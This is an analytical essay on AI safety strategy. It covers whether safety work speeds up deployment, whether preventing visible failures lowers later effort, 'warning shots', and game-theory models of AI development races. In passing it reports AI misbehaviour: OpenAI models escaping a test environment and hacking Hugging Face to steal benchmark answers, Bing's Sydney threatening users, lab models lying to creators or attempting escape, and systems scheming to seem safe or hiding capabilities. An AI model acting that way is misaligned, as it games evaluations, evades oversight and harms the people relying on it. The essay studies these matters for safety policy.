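Companies may also respond to safety work by releasing models sooner. *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (Wei Dai, 2025) calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to allow deployment until somebody solves it. One example is a model that helps users build biological weapons. Illegible problems are obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so leaders may deploy a model without solving them. Dai's follow-up, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, lists possible examples, such as dangers from the way people and AI systems interact.

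Suppose leaders will deploy once they have solved the problems they can see. Those will take five years to solve, and a hidden problem will take eight. Extra work that solves the visible problems in four years brings deployment forward and leaves one year less to work on the hidden one. If a researcher instead gets leaders to understand the hidden problem, the leaders will wait eight years and have reason to put their own staff on it. This is why Dai considers making a problem legible almost as good as solving it. Once leaders understand the problem, researchers should consider moving to another hidden one, because more work on the first may only speed up deployment.

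The argument assumes that leaders will delay deployment until the visible problems are solved. If they would deploy in year five regardless, solving those problems sooner would make the model safer without speeding up its release. One commenter noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had called itself MechaHitler. Another discussed Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic, which had prompted Dai's post. This commenter thought Anthropic was extremely unlikely to slow down because of flaws in the document that sets out how its models should behave, so Carlsmith's work would improve the document without bringing dangerous AI any closer. Dai replied to a similar objection that the argument still applies to whichever problems do hold up deployment.

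The commenter who defended Carlsmith's move also argued that safety work is probably most valuable just before AI becomes dangerously capable. At that point, researchers will be able to reproduce many of the problems in experiments, which makes them easier to see and solve. This weakens the case for avoiding legible problems, though more people will probably be working on them by then.

Wentworth distrusted any argument against making things better that relies on other people responding badly. Dai replied that the case against advancing AI capabilities relies on much the same reasoning, since a more capable model does harm only if someone deploys it too early or fails to secure it. Wentworth thought capabilities research was different because it builds the dangerous thing directly. He was more worried that work on visible problems often makes hidden ones worse, citing reinforcement learning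 from human feedback as his main example.

Dai's follow-up suggests that researchers may do more good by convincing leaders that they are probably missing important problems than by explaining each hidden problem separately. Leaders might then stop treating a list of solved problems as proof of safety. One reader commented that alignment work at AI companies is almost by definition work on legible problems, except when staff help their colleagues see the illegible ones.

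### Looking safe and being safe

Remmelt (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, made a broader case against working on safety at the leading AI companies. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do. Remmelt thinks nobody can make such general systems reliably safe while companies expand them so quickly, so safety researchers add very little safety. But a safety team helps a company recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and reassure customers. Remmelt considers restrictions from outside the realistic way to make a company safe. Outsiders will impose them only if they think the company is dangerous, so a safety team prevents them by making the company look safer.

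Owen Cotton-Barratt agreed that this conclusion follows if safety teams improve a company's image much more than its safety, but he doubted that they do. Imperfect methods might keep AI systems under control long enough for those systems to do crucial safety research. Capabilities researchers who work beside worried colleagues may take troubling signs more seriously. A team that monitors dangerous capabilities could even make a company look less safe. He also doubted that investors and regulators can tell a strong safety team from a weak one. If they can't, a good researcher who stays away makes the company less safe without damaging its reputation. Remmelt called this last point fair, but thought companies could use capability monitoring to advertise how powerful their models were.

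Remmelt wanted people to treat this as more than an individual decision, and argued in a comment on the LessWrong copy of the post that if careers advisers and the wider AI safety community publicly refused to support these companies, many people would see that the work needed restricting. Another commenter replied that if one researcher turns down a job, somebody less skilled and less worried will take it, and the company will go on reassuring the public almost as well. Both could be right, because a refusal by hundreds of people might change what outsiders see even if one person's refusal does not.

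Benjamin Hilton replied for 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives careers advice, that technical safety research at these companies was not harmful on balance. He thought working there could be the best step for some people, even outside safety roles. In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, Koehler (2024) summed up the charity's view as "it's complicated". That May, the charity had revised its advice because events over the previous year had made it more concerned about such jobs. It still held that some roles, such as securing models against theft, can reduce risk even if the company as a whole makes things more dangerous.

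Employees can also use models and computing power that outsiders lack, as *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* points out. But *Several promising software engineers have asked me* argues that one more researcher is unlikely to improve the odds substantially, and that a binding agreement might stop that person from taking an important discovery outside the company.

Derek Shiller, another commenter on Remmelt's post, suggested that safety staff could leave a record of internal concerns and blow the whistle on reckless behaviour. Remmelt's verdict depended partly on whether they would do so. Much also depends on how much a safety team changes what regulators and investors believe, which neither side had measured.

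### Research that companies may not use

If companies won't pay for a kind of safety research, they may not use it either. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* (P(doom) means the probability of an AI catastrophe) argues that without regulation, only cautious companies will adopt costly new safeguards. Testing and retraining would slow those companies down, investors would prefer their rivals, and reckless companies would take the lead. The author says the weakest premise may be that caution slows a company down. Business customers may prefer safer suppliers, for instance, and a reckless company may suffer a failure that sets it back.

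If this argument is right, technical research and regulation are complements. Researchers work out which safeguards are needed, and a law makes every company adopt them. Policy work can then bring in far more effort than it takes, though it may also provoke opposition. The September 2026 post predicts that technology companies will lobby harder if donors put much more money into advocacy. It argues that they probably could not offset all of that advocacy, because extra lobbying has diminishing returns and many people distrust the industry.

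Treaty verification researchers look for ways to check whether countries are keeping an agreement to limit AI. Companies have little commercial reason to pay for this work, so a contribution to it displaces little that they would have funded anyway, but the work is of limited use unless governments want a treaty.

It is harder to tell whether companies would pay anyway for evaluations, which test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Outside evaluators, like the ten testers in the earlier example, may displace a company's own staff or find a fault that makes it hire more people. Guest and colleagues add that outside auditors have less incentive to find that a model is safe, and a company can't supply that independence itself.

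The table gives a rough response rate for each kind of work. All the numbers are judgements.

| Kind of work | Likely response rate | Main reason | Basis for the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product reliability | −0.7 to −1 | Companies lose customers if they neglect it | September 2026 post; Guest and colleagues |
| Evaluations | −0.5 to above 0 | Outside tests replace some of a company's own but may reveal faults that need more work | Judgement |
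| Basic theory | −0.2 to 0 | It has little commercial use in the near term | September 2026 post |
| Policy | Below 0 if it mainly provokes lobbying; well above 0 if it leads to an effective law | A law can oblige every company to do more | September 2026 post for the lobbying; otherwise judgement |
| Treaty verification | About 0; above 0 if it helps to bring about a treaty | Companies have little reason to fund it | September 2026 post for the neglect; otherwise judgement |

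## Whether preventing visible failures reduces later safety effort

Companies have stronger commercial reasons to work on safety just after a public failure than when nothing has gone wrong for a while. The second half of the September 2026 post builds on this to describe a loop. Warning signs make companies, governments and the public more aware of the risk, which leads them to put in more effort. That effort prevents further warning signs, so awareness fades and effort falls again.

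The author compares the loop to a thermostat. A fire lit in a room with a thermostat warms it for a while, but then the heating turns down and the temperature returns to where it was. Similarly, when an outsider prevents failures, companies and governments may do less safety work.

This can happen even with work that no company would have paid for, where direct displacement is zero.

### The loop in numbers

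The post gives no figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose companies and governments are satisfied with a total of 50 units of safety effort. Whenever the total differs from 50, they close half the gap in the next period. An outsider then starts adding 10 units every period.

| Period | Outsider | Others | Total effort | Gain over 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 45 | 55 | 5 |
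| 3 | 10 | 42.5 | 52.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 41.25 | 51.25 | 1.25 |
| Long run | 10 | 40 | 50 | 0 |

Although the outsider keeps contributing 10 units in every period, the gains add up to only 20 unit-periods in total, where a unit-period is one unit of effort for one period. The response rate starts at zero, falls to minus 0.5 and then minus 0.75, and approaches minus one.

The extra effort makes less difference if a dangerous model appears later. In period 1, total effort is 10 units higher than it would have been, but by period 5 the difference is only about 0.6 units. If others react more slowly and close only a tenth of the gap each period, the gain adds up to 100 unit-periods.

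If an outsider leaves after others have cut their own effort to 40 units, the total falls to 40, and others need several periods to bring it back up. The shortfalls add up to 20 unit-periods, which cancels the earlier gain. In this model, a temporary project only moves effort to an earlier date, which helps if the danger comes while the project is running and does harm if it comes just afterwards.

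The level of effort that satisfies people may also change. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a benchmark, as Platformer reported in *A big week for AI denialism*. The September post takes the view that this level had been rising as AI became more capable and harder to align, and that OpenAI's effort had not kept up. If the level rises by 5 units each period and others still close half the gap, they will always be about 10 units short. An outsider could fill that gap with 10 units, but would have to add 5 more every period to keep it filled.

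All of this assumes that people cut safety effort as readily as they add it. Laws and government institutes often outlast the alarm that led to them. If others are slow to cut back, an outsider's work displaces less of their effort. But the effort prompted by a visible failure would also last longer, so preventing the failure means losing more later effort.

### Problems that cause no alarm

The loop responds only to problems people can see. Suppose a model has ten faults. Eight cause embarrassing failures, and the other two will show only when the model is much more powerful. Developers fix the eight, the failures stop, and companies and governments relax. If each new generation of models adds two hidden faults, there will be ten hidden faults after four more generations, and nobody will have seen any new reason to worry. The author accepts that effort can match the visible warning signs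 and still be far too low, for instance if AI systems are scheming to seem nice.

Developers can also remove the signs of a problem without fixing it. In early 2023, Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, threatened users. In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, argues that the patches that followed fixed nothing fundamental. According to Gwern, newer models learned about Sydney from the many articles and posts about it, and by 2024 people could bring out a similar character in one of Meta's models, though few people still found it alarming.

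Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that AI developers can learn from small accidents as engineers learn from air crashes, though some people value small accidents mainly for that reason. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of the fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967. NASA's engineers understood every component of the spacecraft, so they could trace the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaky coolant line. Nobody understands an AI model in that much detail. When a model misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, so the public sees fewer failures whether or not the danger has fallen.

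### The case for leaving failures visible

According to the September post, paying for work that reduces warning signs may be mostly useless. It would add to long-run effort only if safety donors could fund more effort than the loop would settle at anyway.

Work that prevents visible failures might even be slightly harmful. Such failures can prompt more safety effort only until AI systems are able to take over, because after that poor safety may lead to a takeover instead of a warning. If safety is likely to be inadequate at that point, the best hope may be an earlier failure that frightens governments into agreeing a treaty. On this view, preventing the failure would also prevent the treaty. The author would therefore welcome more warning signs if they reduced safety only slightly. The argument does not apply to work that leaves the number of visible failures unchanged, such as research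 on treaty verification or on alignment methods for much later systems.

An obvious objection is that a failure large enough to change policy could ruin or kill people who never agreed to take part, while the benefit to everyone else is speculative. Some researchers who take the argument seriously still reject any attempt to cause a failure, and say that anyone who knows of a safeguard that would save lives should put it in place. They use the argument only when choosing which field of research to spend years on, because the effects of that choice are hard to predict.

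Nobody knows when AI will become able to cause a catastrophe, and the author says it could be soon. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a failure people expect to be small turns into a disaster nobody can stop. To make up for that, the alarm it causes in the other 95% of cases would have to cut the later risk by several percentage points. Anyone deciding whether to let a failure happen would also have to judge its size in advance, and the abilities of these systems have often surprised their developers.

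Governments may also overreact or choose the wrong measures. The author concedes that their response could be late and uneven, and either too weak or too strong. Hasty rules might hold back the most careful developers and leave reckless ones alone. A frightened government might take over AI development and run it less safely than the companies did.

The author also concedes that small failures, if nobody prevents them, may prompt companies to do the work that prevents large ones. This weakens the argument, because holding back would then produce several small failures and no treaty. The author therefore calls the work only slightly harmful, but this also means there is little to gain by not doing it. Donors still have a reason to prefer work that others would not replace, but there is hardly any reason to leave people unprotected.

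### Whether failures bring in useful effort

The argument depends on people responding well to a failure, and there are good reasons to think they sometimes would. Politicians find it hard to defend costly rules against a danger that has never hurt anyone, and a failure gives them something specific to prevent. According to the September post, a friend of its author who lobbies German politicians about AI finds that they are often shocked when he explains the Hugging Face incident in detail.

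In a March 2026 report, Chatham House, a policy institute in London, argued that a significant disruption will probably be necessary to break the deadlock over global AI governance. A crisis concentrates attention, creates urgency, and can temporarily let some officials act without everyone's consent. The Chernobyl disaster, for example, led to binding agreements on nuclear safety that Cold War tensions had blocked. But Chatham House found that crises guarantee nothing, and that the opportunity passes as attention moves elsewhere.

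Gwern thinks the idea of a warning shot is confused. By definition, nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, so people can always take it as evidence that the danger was small. Whether an event counts as a warning depends on what people conclude from it, and they disagree, so someone who promises to worry about AI after a warning shot is promising only to worry after an event that makes them worry.

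Early attempts at deception by AI will probably look clumsy or even endearing. Gwern compares them to a small child's threat to kill someone, which adults find funny because they know the child will almost certainly grow out of it. Nobody has the same assurance about AI. In many industrial accidents, investigators find that staff had learned to carry on after a long series of earlier faults did no immediate harm.

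The reaction to the Hugging Face incident somewhat supports Gwern's view. Many people became more worried, but in *What if We’re Already “Solving” Alignment?* the political commentator Richard Hanania (2026) thought they were underrating the case for optimism. He compared the incident to testing cars with no seatbelts, airbags or automatic brakes and finding that they killed a lot of crash-test dummies.

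Even deadly AI failures might not persuade sceptics. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, took part in a project with people who disagreed about AI risk. The sceptics put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 0.1%, and said they would raise it only to 0.25% if a series of AI failures killed 100,000 people or caused more than $10 billion in damage. The more worried participants would have lowered their estimates, presumably because they expected such failures to bring a strong response. The sceptics' answer is therefore hard to interpret, because they might have become much more worried about the technology but also expected governments to deal with it.

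People may also not realise that an AI system caused a disaster. A campaigner for a pause in AI development imagined a system that killed several thousand intensive-care patients because it had calculated that this would minimise cost and suffering. Some hospitals would blame power cuts and others a faulty software update, while relatives might suspect murder. By the time investigators found the true cause, much of the public would have lost interest, and when something similar happened again it would be old news. The campaigner thought people would recognise a failure as a warning only if they already understood the danger.

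People who recognise the danger may still respond badly. A disaster might increase fear without teaching anyone how to make AI safe, and it might convince governments that AI is powerful enough to be worth racing for. One researcher, who already thought humanity's chances were very poor, guessed that a large AI disaster decades before AGI would have an 85% chance of no major effect, a 12% chance of making things a lot worse and a 3% chance of making them a lot better. The researcher called these numbers unreliable, but if they are roughly right, more failures would do more harm than good.

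Yudkowsky and Soares expect any survivable disaster to involve a fairly weak AI system, since people would not recover from a fight with a much stronger one. They think this would make it easy to draw the wrong lesson. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies could say the real danger was misuse and they must hurry to build AI that defends against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, they could say the model had not been clever enough to notice and the solution was a cleverer model. Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, had already argued that governments did far less about future pandemics than they needed to after the warning of COVID-19.

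Governments may also take AI risk seriously without a disaster. *Warning shots*, a 2026 post from the newsletter The Real AI, argues that politicians could usually wait for a disaster before acting because their own lives were not at risk. But a single AI failure could kill everyone, including them. Governments took nuclear weapons seriously before anyone had detonated one, and the post predicts that they will treat AI the same way once they understand it. A commenter replied that most people form beliefs about such things emotionally and find it hard to learn from abstract predictions, but thought vivid scenarios could move them emotionally without a disaster.

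Oliver Guest, who co-wrote *Safeguarding the safeguards*, has suggested thinking less about failures and more about what he calls risk awareness moments. In *Risk Awareness Moments (Rams)*, he defines one as a point after which concern is high enough that extreme measures become "possible, though not inevitable". The cause could be an accident, a book or a gradual change of opinion. Guest gives three reasons why action might still fall short. There may be too little time to put measures in place. People who learn how dangerous AI is may also learn how useful it could be, and accept the risk in the hope of benefits such as a much longer life. Countries that agree about the danger may still not trust each other to slow down.

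### What a failure would need to be like

People who want to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans have proposed conditions that a failure would have to meet to bring about a halt. It would have to surprise people, since an event everyone expected gives them no reason to change their minds. They would have to believe that AI caused it, and it would have to make them want to restrain AI, because a failure can just as easily lead to calls for more AI. It would also have to be sudden, vivid, and early enough for governments to act.

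Few of the disasters people usually imagine meet all these conditions. A pandemic that someone started with AI's help would be sudden and terrible, but investigators might never establish that AI had played a part. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from. Governments would probably also want more AI to help them develop vaccines.

A cyberattack on a power grid or fuel supply would be easier to connect with AI, but it might not surprise people unless it was much worse than earlier attacks. In 2021, before capable AI agents existed, a ransomware attack led the American company Colonial Pipeline to shut down a major fuel pipeline. Drivers queued for petrol and the White House became involved. Companies would again have a ready answer, which is to use AI to defend against AI.

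Military uses of AI are even less likely to lead to restraint, because a general who sees a rival's drones defeat a much larger force will probably want better drones.

If AI failures get slightly worse every month, people may also get used to each step and never demand action. A failure has to stand out from earlier ones to cause alarm, so one that would have done so in 2022 may attract little notice a few years later.

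### Demonstrations that hurt nobody

Researchers can make a problem visible before it harms anyone. For example, they can put a model in a simulated company, give it an opportunity to deceive its overseers, and publish what it does. A convincing demonstration may increase safety effort, and if the developer then fixes the fault, the public still knows that it existed.

Such demonstrations have had less effect than many people once hoped. Yudkowsky and Soares recall that around 2010, some people expected the world to take notice if an AI system ever lied to its creators or tried to escape. Models have since done both in laboratory tests, and drew little reaction. The models did so only some of the time and in artificial situations, and might have been playing a role. Developers also have reasons to play down alarming results, so experts seldom agree on what a test means.

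Researchers who exaggerate weak evidence to get attention may find that nobody believes them later. Publishing every result as it comes may also get people used to bad news. One suggestion is for government AI safety institutes to gather their results into a single prominent report every six months. The cognitive scientist Rachit Dubey has found that people see more urgency in climate data when it shows whether a lake froze each winter than when it shows a temperature curve. Similarly, a safety report might convey more urgency by stating whether any model can now escape a standard test environment than by giving a score that rises a few points each time.

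Another suggestion is to agree on what a test result would mean before running the test. Researchers could ask a minister or a company's board what result would convince them that something had to change, and then design the test with them. The minister or board would find it harder to dismiss a result they had described in advance as alarming. Even without a binding promise, they would have thought about their response before they had a reason to make excuses.

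### Preparing a response in advance

The political scientist John Kingdon argued that major policy change needs three things at once: people must recognise a problem, experts must have a workable solution, and the politics must be favourable. The Option Space, a newsletter, applies this argument to AI warning shots. A failure mainly gets people to recognise the problem. In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, gabsherm notes that the opportunity for change is brief and unpredictable, so the groups with the most influence are those that already have proposals and know the people who can adopt them.

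Leicht argues in *Against Wake-Up Calls* that people who hope for a wake-up call often fail to prepare for it. When critics say that a proposal is politically impossible, its supporters reply that an AI-driven shock will soon make it possible, but they seldom say what kind of shock they expect or how it would lead to their policy.

To illustrate what preparation could be worth, again with invented numbers, suppose there is a 30% chance of a serious but survivable AI failure, and an unprepared government would respond with an effective law 10% of the time. If preparation raises that 10% to 30%, the overall chance of getting such a law by this route rises from 3% to 9%. If the government stayed unprepared but the chance of a failure rose to 50%, the overall chance of a law would reach only 5%, and the extra failures would hurt people. Preparation makes warnings more useful, and it can also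 make a harmful response less likely.

Chatham House identifies four things that affect whether a crisis leads to lasting change: how people frame it, who has legitimate authority to act, whether institutions already exist to carry out decisions, and whether the main actors' incentives align. It concludes that regulators responded effectively to the 2008 financial crisis partly because they already had the necessary institutions and expertise, whereas disputed facts and weak international bodies hampered the response to COVID-19. For AI, it suggests investing in safety institutes and agreeing on emergency procedures before a crisis. It also expects governments to cooperate most readily after an event that harms all the major powers alike, because none of them can treat it as a rival's problem.

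A plan that is ready when a disaster happens may still be the wrong one. Yudkowsky and Soares note that some American officials already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and used the attacks as a reason to do it. They suggest that politicians already worried about superintelligence could use a minor AI disaster in a similar way, even if the AI that caused it was much weaker than a superintelligence. But AI companies and defence ministries will have their own plans, and a call for more AI may be easier to agree to than a call for less.

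Some measures prepared in advance could also keep safety effort from falling once people stop worrying. After the financial crisis, regulators began to score the world's largest banks, and a bank whose score passes a threshold automatically faces closer supervision and must hold more capital. A similar rule for AI could require more safety work whenever a model passed a set level of capability, even if nothing had gone wrong for years. Companies would then have less freedom to cut back when an outsider's work made failures rarer. The rule would depend on tests that can measure dangerous capabilities and on models not hiding them.

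## When greater danger makes competing developers slow down

Delay is also a form of safety effort, but a company that waits for safety research to catch up may lose its customers to a rival that doesn't wait. Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of such races to work out when developers slow down as the danger grows. In each model they look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer could do better by changing only its own choice.

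### A race in which safety costs speed

Many later models build on *Racing to the Precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates and extends it.

Several teams race to build AI powerful enough to transform society. Each team has a capability, which is how fast it could work without precautions. It also chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI causes no disaster. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. Winning is worth 1, and a disaster leaves everyone with 0. Enmity, e, measures how bad a rival's victory is compared with a disaster, so when e is 0.5, losing to a rival is half as bad.

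Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, enmity is 0.5 and the leader is ahead by 0.2. The leader can then set its safety as high as 0.4 and still win. To overtake, the second team would have to set its own safety below 0.2, which would make its victory worth less than 0.2. Letting the leader win is worth 0.2 to the second team, because there is a 40% chance of no disaster and a rival's victory is worth half as much as one's own. If the leader's safety were any higher, the second team would do better by cutting its own safety and overtaking. In general, the leader's safety is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

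Greater danger can raise or lower the leader's safety. If a disaster comes to look twice as bad compared with losing, enmity halves and the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.8. But if safety slows teams down more, the same lead allows less of it. For two teams with enmity of 0.5 and capabilities equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is 42%. If safety slows them down twice as much, the chance rises to 67%, about the same as with five teams and the original slowdown.

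### Racing or pacing

The teams in that model choose only once, whereas the two firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) can change speed at any moment and respond to each other.

Each firm develops at a speed from zero (a pause) to one (the fastest possible), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or of society's preparedness, rises at a fixed speed, g, between zero and one. There is no danger while neither firm is above the threshold. Once the more advanced firm passes it, both firms face the risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The hazard, which is the rate at which a disaster arrives, stays the same or grows as the gap between capability and safety widens.

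A firm's profit grows at a rate α when it develops at full speed and shrinks at a smaller rate β when its rival does. Firms care only about profit, and would slow down more readily if they also cared about the harm to everyone else.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In one, both firms always race. In the other, a firm that is behind races, while a leader may race a little further but then waits for its rival or safety to catch up. Once both firms are at the threshold, they advance only as fast as it does.

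The result is easiest to follow if the hazard is a constant, h, whenever capability is above the threshold. Suppose the firms are level and exactly at the threshold. If both keep pace with safety, their profits grow at g(α − β) and they are in no danger. If both race, profits grow at α − β but disaster arrives at rate h. Racing is better for both of them if

h < (1 − g)(α − β).

Below this cutoff, pacing cannot last because either firm would gain by racing alone. A firm that races alone does at least as well as it would if both raced, and it does better when both race than when both pace.

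The other cutoff comes from asking whether racing can last. Suppose a leader at the threshold faces a rival that will always race. By slowing to the speed of safety for a while, the leader avoids the hazard but gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α. The rival's speed doesn't change, so β plays no part. If

h > (1 − g)α,

slowing down pays even against a rival that never will, so it cannot be an equilibrium for both firms always to race.

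Between the cutoffs, either racing or pacing can last. Both firms would earn more if both paced, but neither can bring this about by slowing down alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up, but the rival keeps racing. The leader earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced throughout.

Pacing also has to begin in time. If capability is already far above the threshold, the existing models stay dangerous during a pause until safety catches up, and the firms lose profits while they wait. When the gap between capability and safety is large enough, the firms do better to keep racing, even if they would have chosen pacing had the two started level.

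### Two ways for alignment to be hard

Alignment could be hard because unsafe models are very likely to cause a disaster, which in this model means a higher hazard, or because safety research progresses slowly, which means a lower g. These two difficulties have opposite effects on how firms behave.

Suppose, with invented figures, that developing at full speed raises a firm's profits at a rate of 20% a year, full-speed development by its rival lowers them at a rate of 10% a year, and the hazard above the threshold is 3% a year.

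| Speed of safety progress, as a share of full speed | Only racing lasts below a hazard of | Only pacing lasts above a hazard of | Result at a hazard of 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 2% | Pacing |
| 75% | 2.5% | 5% | Either |
| 50% | 5% | 10% | Racing |

When safety research advances almost as fast as capabilities can, a firm gives up little by holding its capabilities to that pace. If safety research moves at only half that speed, the firm gives up a lot, and a 3% hazard is no longer enough to hold it back, though a 12% hazard would be. Fudenberg and Koh prove more generally that faster safety progress and a higher hazard both favour pacing. Greater patience about future profits also favours it when the hazard grows with the gap between capabilities and safety.

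A contribution's effect therefore depends on the kind of safety work. Research that speeds up the threshold makes firms more willing to wait, so others add restraint too. Research that makes it less dangerous to run ahead of the threshold can have the opposite effect. Suppose the safety speed is 75% and such research cuts the hazard from 6% to 2% a year. Before the cut, pacing is the only outcome that lasts, and firms that start level with safety face no danger. After it, those firms race, and the danger they face rises from zero to 2% a year.

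### Hidden progress and trust

AI companies often use new models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag between developing a capability and deploying it. Until the capability is deployed, rivals can't see it, and it brings in no profit and creates no risk.

A firm that secretly stops pacing can race until its rival notices. If safety advances at 75% of full speed, two years of secret racing would build a lead worth half a year of full-speed progress. The rival may then start racing too, but it won't close the gap if both go at full speed. The longer the rival would take to notice, the more tempting secret racing is.

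With the figures above (a safety speed of 75% and a discount rate of 15% a year), pacing can continue despite a lag of up to about 2.9 years if the hazard is 3%. If the hazard is 2.6%, just above the lower cutoff, the longest workable lag is only about six months. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can continue however long the lag is. An outside evaluator who reports on internal models shortens the lag, so this work can be valuable even if the evaluator never finds a fault.

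Learning a rival's position can also be dangerous. Armstrong and his co-authors found that teams may take more risk when they know each other's capabilities. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, studied states racing to deploy a dangerous military technology. States that learned they were far apart in capability competed less, while those that learned they were close cut safety drastically to win. On balance, the study found less risk when capabilities were public than when each state knew only its own.

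Firms also need to believe that a rival would stop if they did. Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), examines this with a simpler choice than the one in the pacing model. Two firms each develop at full speed until they stop, and can't restart. The danger comes from developing new capabilities, so it ends when both have stopped.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop no later than the point where a firm would choose to stop even if it thought its rival's progress was frozen. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and have no reason to go on. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, there can be an equilibrium in which neither ever stops, and disaster is then certain.

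Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops. They consider a case in which each firm would like to stop immediately if the other did too. When trust is low, the firms always race until disaster. At middling levels of trust, they may stop at once or never. When trust is high, two firms that are both willing to stop are very unlikely to race forever.

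At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can at first do harm. A firm loses less by continuing until it has confirmed that its rival has stopped, and if both firms wait for that confirmation, neither stops first. Detection has to become even faster before stopping early is worthwhile again.

### When a worse disaster changes nothing

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion. Two states are close to deploying artificial general intelligence. Whoever deploys first pays a cost, I, and with probability π the system is safe and brings a prize, V. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each state D. If the winner takes the whole prize, the payoffs are:

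- Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: −(1 − π)D

A state prefers to lead if the first is larger than the second. The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both, so it cancels, and the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the decision. The state deploys whenever V > I/π.

Suppose deployment costs 10, the chance of safety is one half and a catastrophe costs each state 100. Each state will deploy for any prize above 20. With a prize of 100, the leader expects to lose 10 by deploying, but the follower expects to lose 50. A state with no rival, counting only its own payoff, would wait until the prize exceeded 120. Someone who counted the harm to both states would wait until it exceeded 220. Tan calls the range from 20 to 120 the suicide region. If the catastrophe costs each state 1,000 instead of 100, the top of that range rises to 1,020 and the bottom stays at 20.

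This is why Tan thinks a warning shot alone would not slow the race. If a serious accident convinces both states that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, D rises on both sides and cancels again. The accident could even speed up the race if each state believes its own system is the safer one. Suppose a state thinks its own system has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 45% chance. Leading then also reduces the risk of catastrophe, and with D at 100 the smallest prize the state will race for falls from 20 to 10. If an accident doubles D, the smallest prize falls to zero.

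An accident may also change the states' beliefs about π, the chance of safety, and π does not cancel out. If both states conclude that this chance is 10% instead of 50%, they need a prize of more than 100 before they deploy. In this model, a warning shot therefore raises the prize they need if it convinces them that the system will probably fail, but changes nothing if it only convinces them that a catastrophe would be terrible.

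Tan expects a warning shot to help if it leads governments to change the payoffs. One option is to require a developer to post a deposit before deployment and forfeit it if an independent body has not certified the system as safe. The penalty would have to be 2D to produce the choice that is best for both states together. Nobody could pay that for a global catastrophe, but a smaller penalty would still raise the threshold. Another option is to share the prize with the follower, who would need about 45% of it in the example where D is 100.

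Bova and colleagues study a similar agreement, in which companies promise part of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. Suppose the companies in the earlier race with enmity of 0.5 pledge half the prize. If they regard the donation as 20% as bad as a disaster, and therefore much less bad than a rival's victory, the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.72. Bova and colleagues found companies would have more reason to sign when the race was more dangerous. The agreement would take effect only once every competitor had joined, so no company would lose by signing first.

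### Whether holding back buys any safety

Tan's result depends on the follower's payoff, which assumes that if one state holds back, its rival still deploys at the same moment and with the same chance of catastrophe. Waiting therefore gives up the prize without making anyone safer.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff in which both sides survive if neither attacks. If the payoff from waiting is zero, the loss from catastrophe no longer cancels out. With the same figures, the prize would have to exceed 120 before a first strike was worthwhile, and that threshold would rise as war became more destructive. Tan also cites a 2025 RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the loss from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first. The players in that study choose before the race begins, whereas Tan's are already racing and expect each other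 to speed up.

A small change to Tan's model connects the two cases. Suppose that if one state holds back, there is a probability q that the other does too, in which case nobody deploys and both get zero. With a prize of 100 and a catastrophic loss of 100, holding back is the better choice only if q is above 80%. If the loss is 1,000, that threshold falls to 8%. Even a little trust between the states therefore makes the size of the catastrophe matter again, and they need less trust to hold back when the catastrophe looks worse.

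In the earlier models, a developer's choice does affect everyone's danger. In Armstrong's model, the second team can overtake the leader only by being less safe. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a leader that slows down keeps the most advanced capability lower for a while, and its rival may join it at the threshold. If the rival will race regardless and has already caught up, slowing down does not reduce the danger in that model either.

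This suggests that a warning shot is more useful when developers can see and respond to each other's restraint. A donor who pays for treaty verification before an accident may therefore influence how much the accident slows developers down. Tan adds that verification could fail near the end of a race, when a state that sees its rival about to win might rush to deploy first, so Tan would combine verification with an agreement to share the prize.

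### Better safety methods and bolder releases

Drivers with better brakes may drive faster, an effect called risk compensation. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find a form of it when two states race to deploy a technology that could harm them both.

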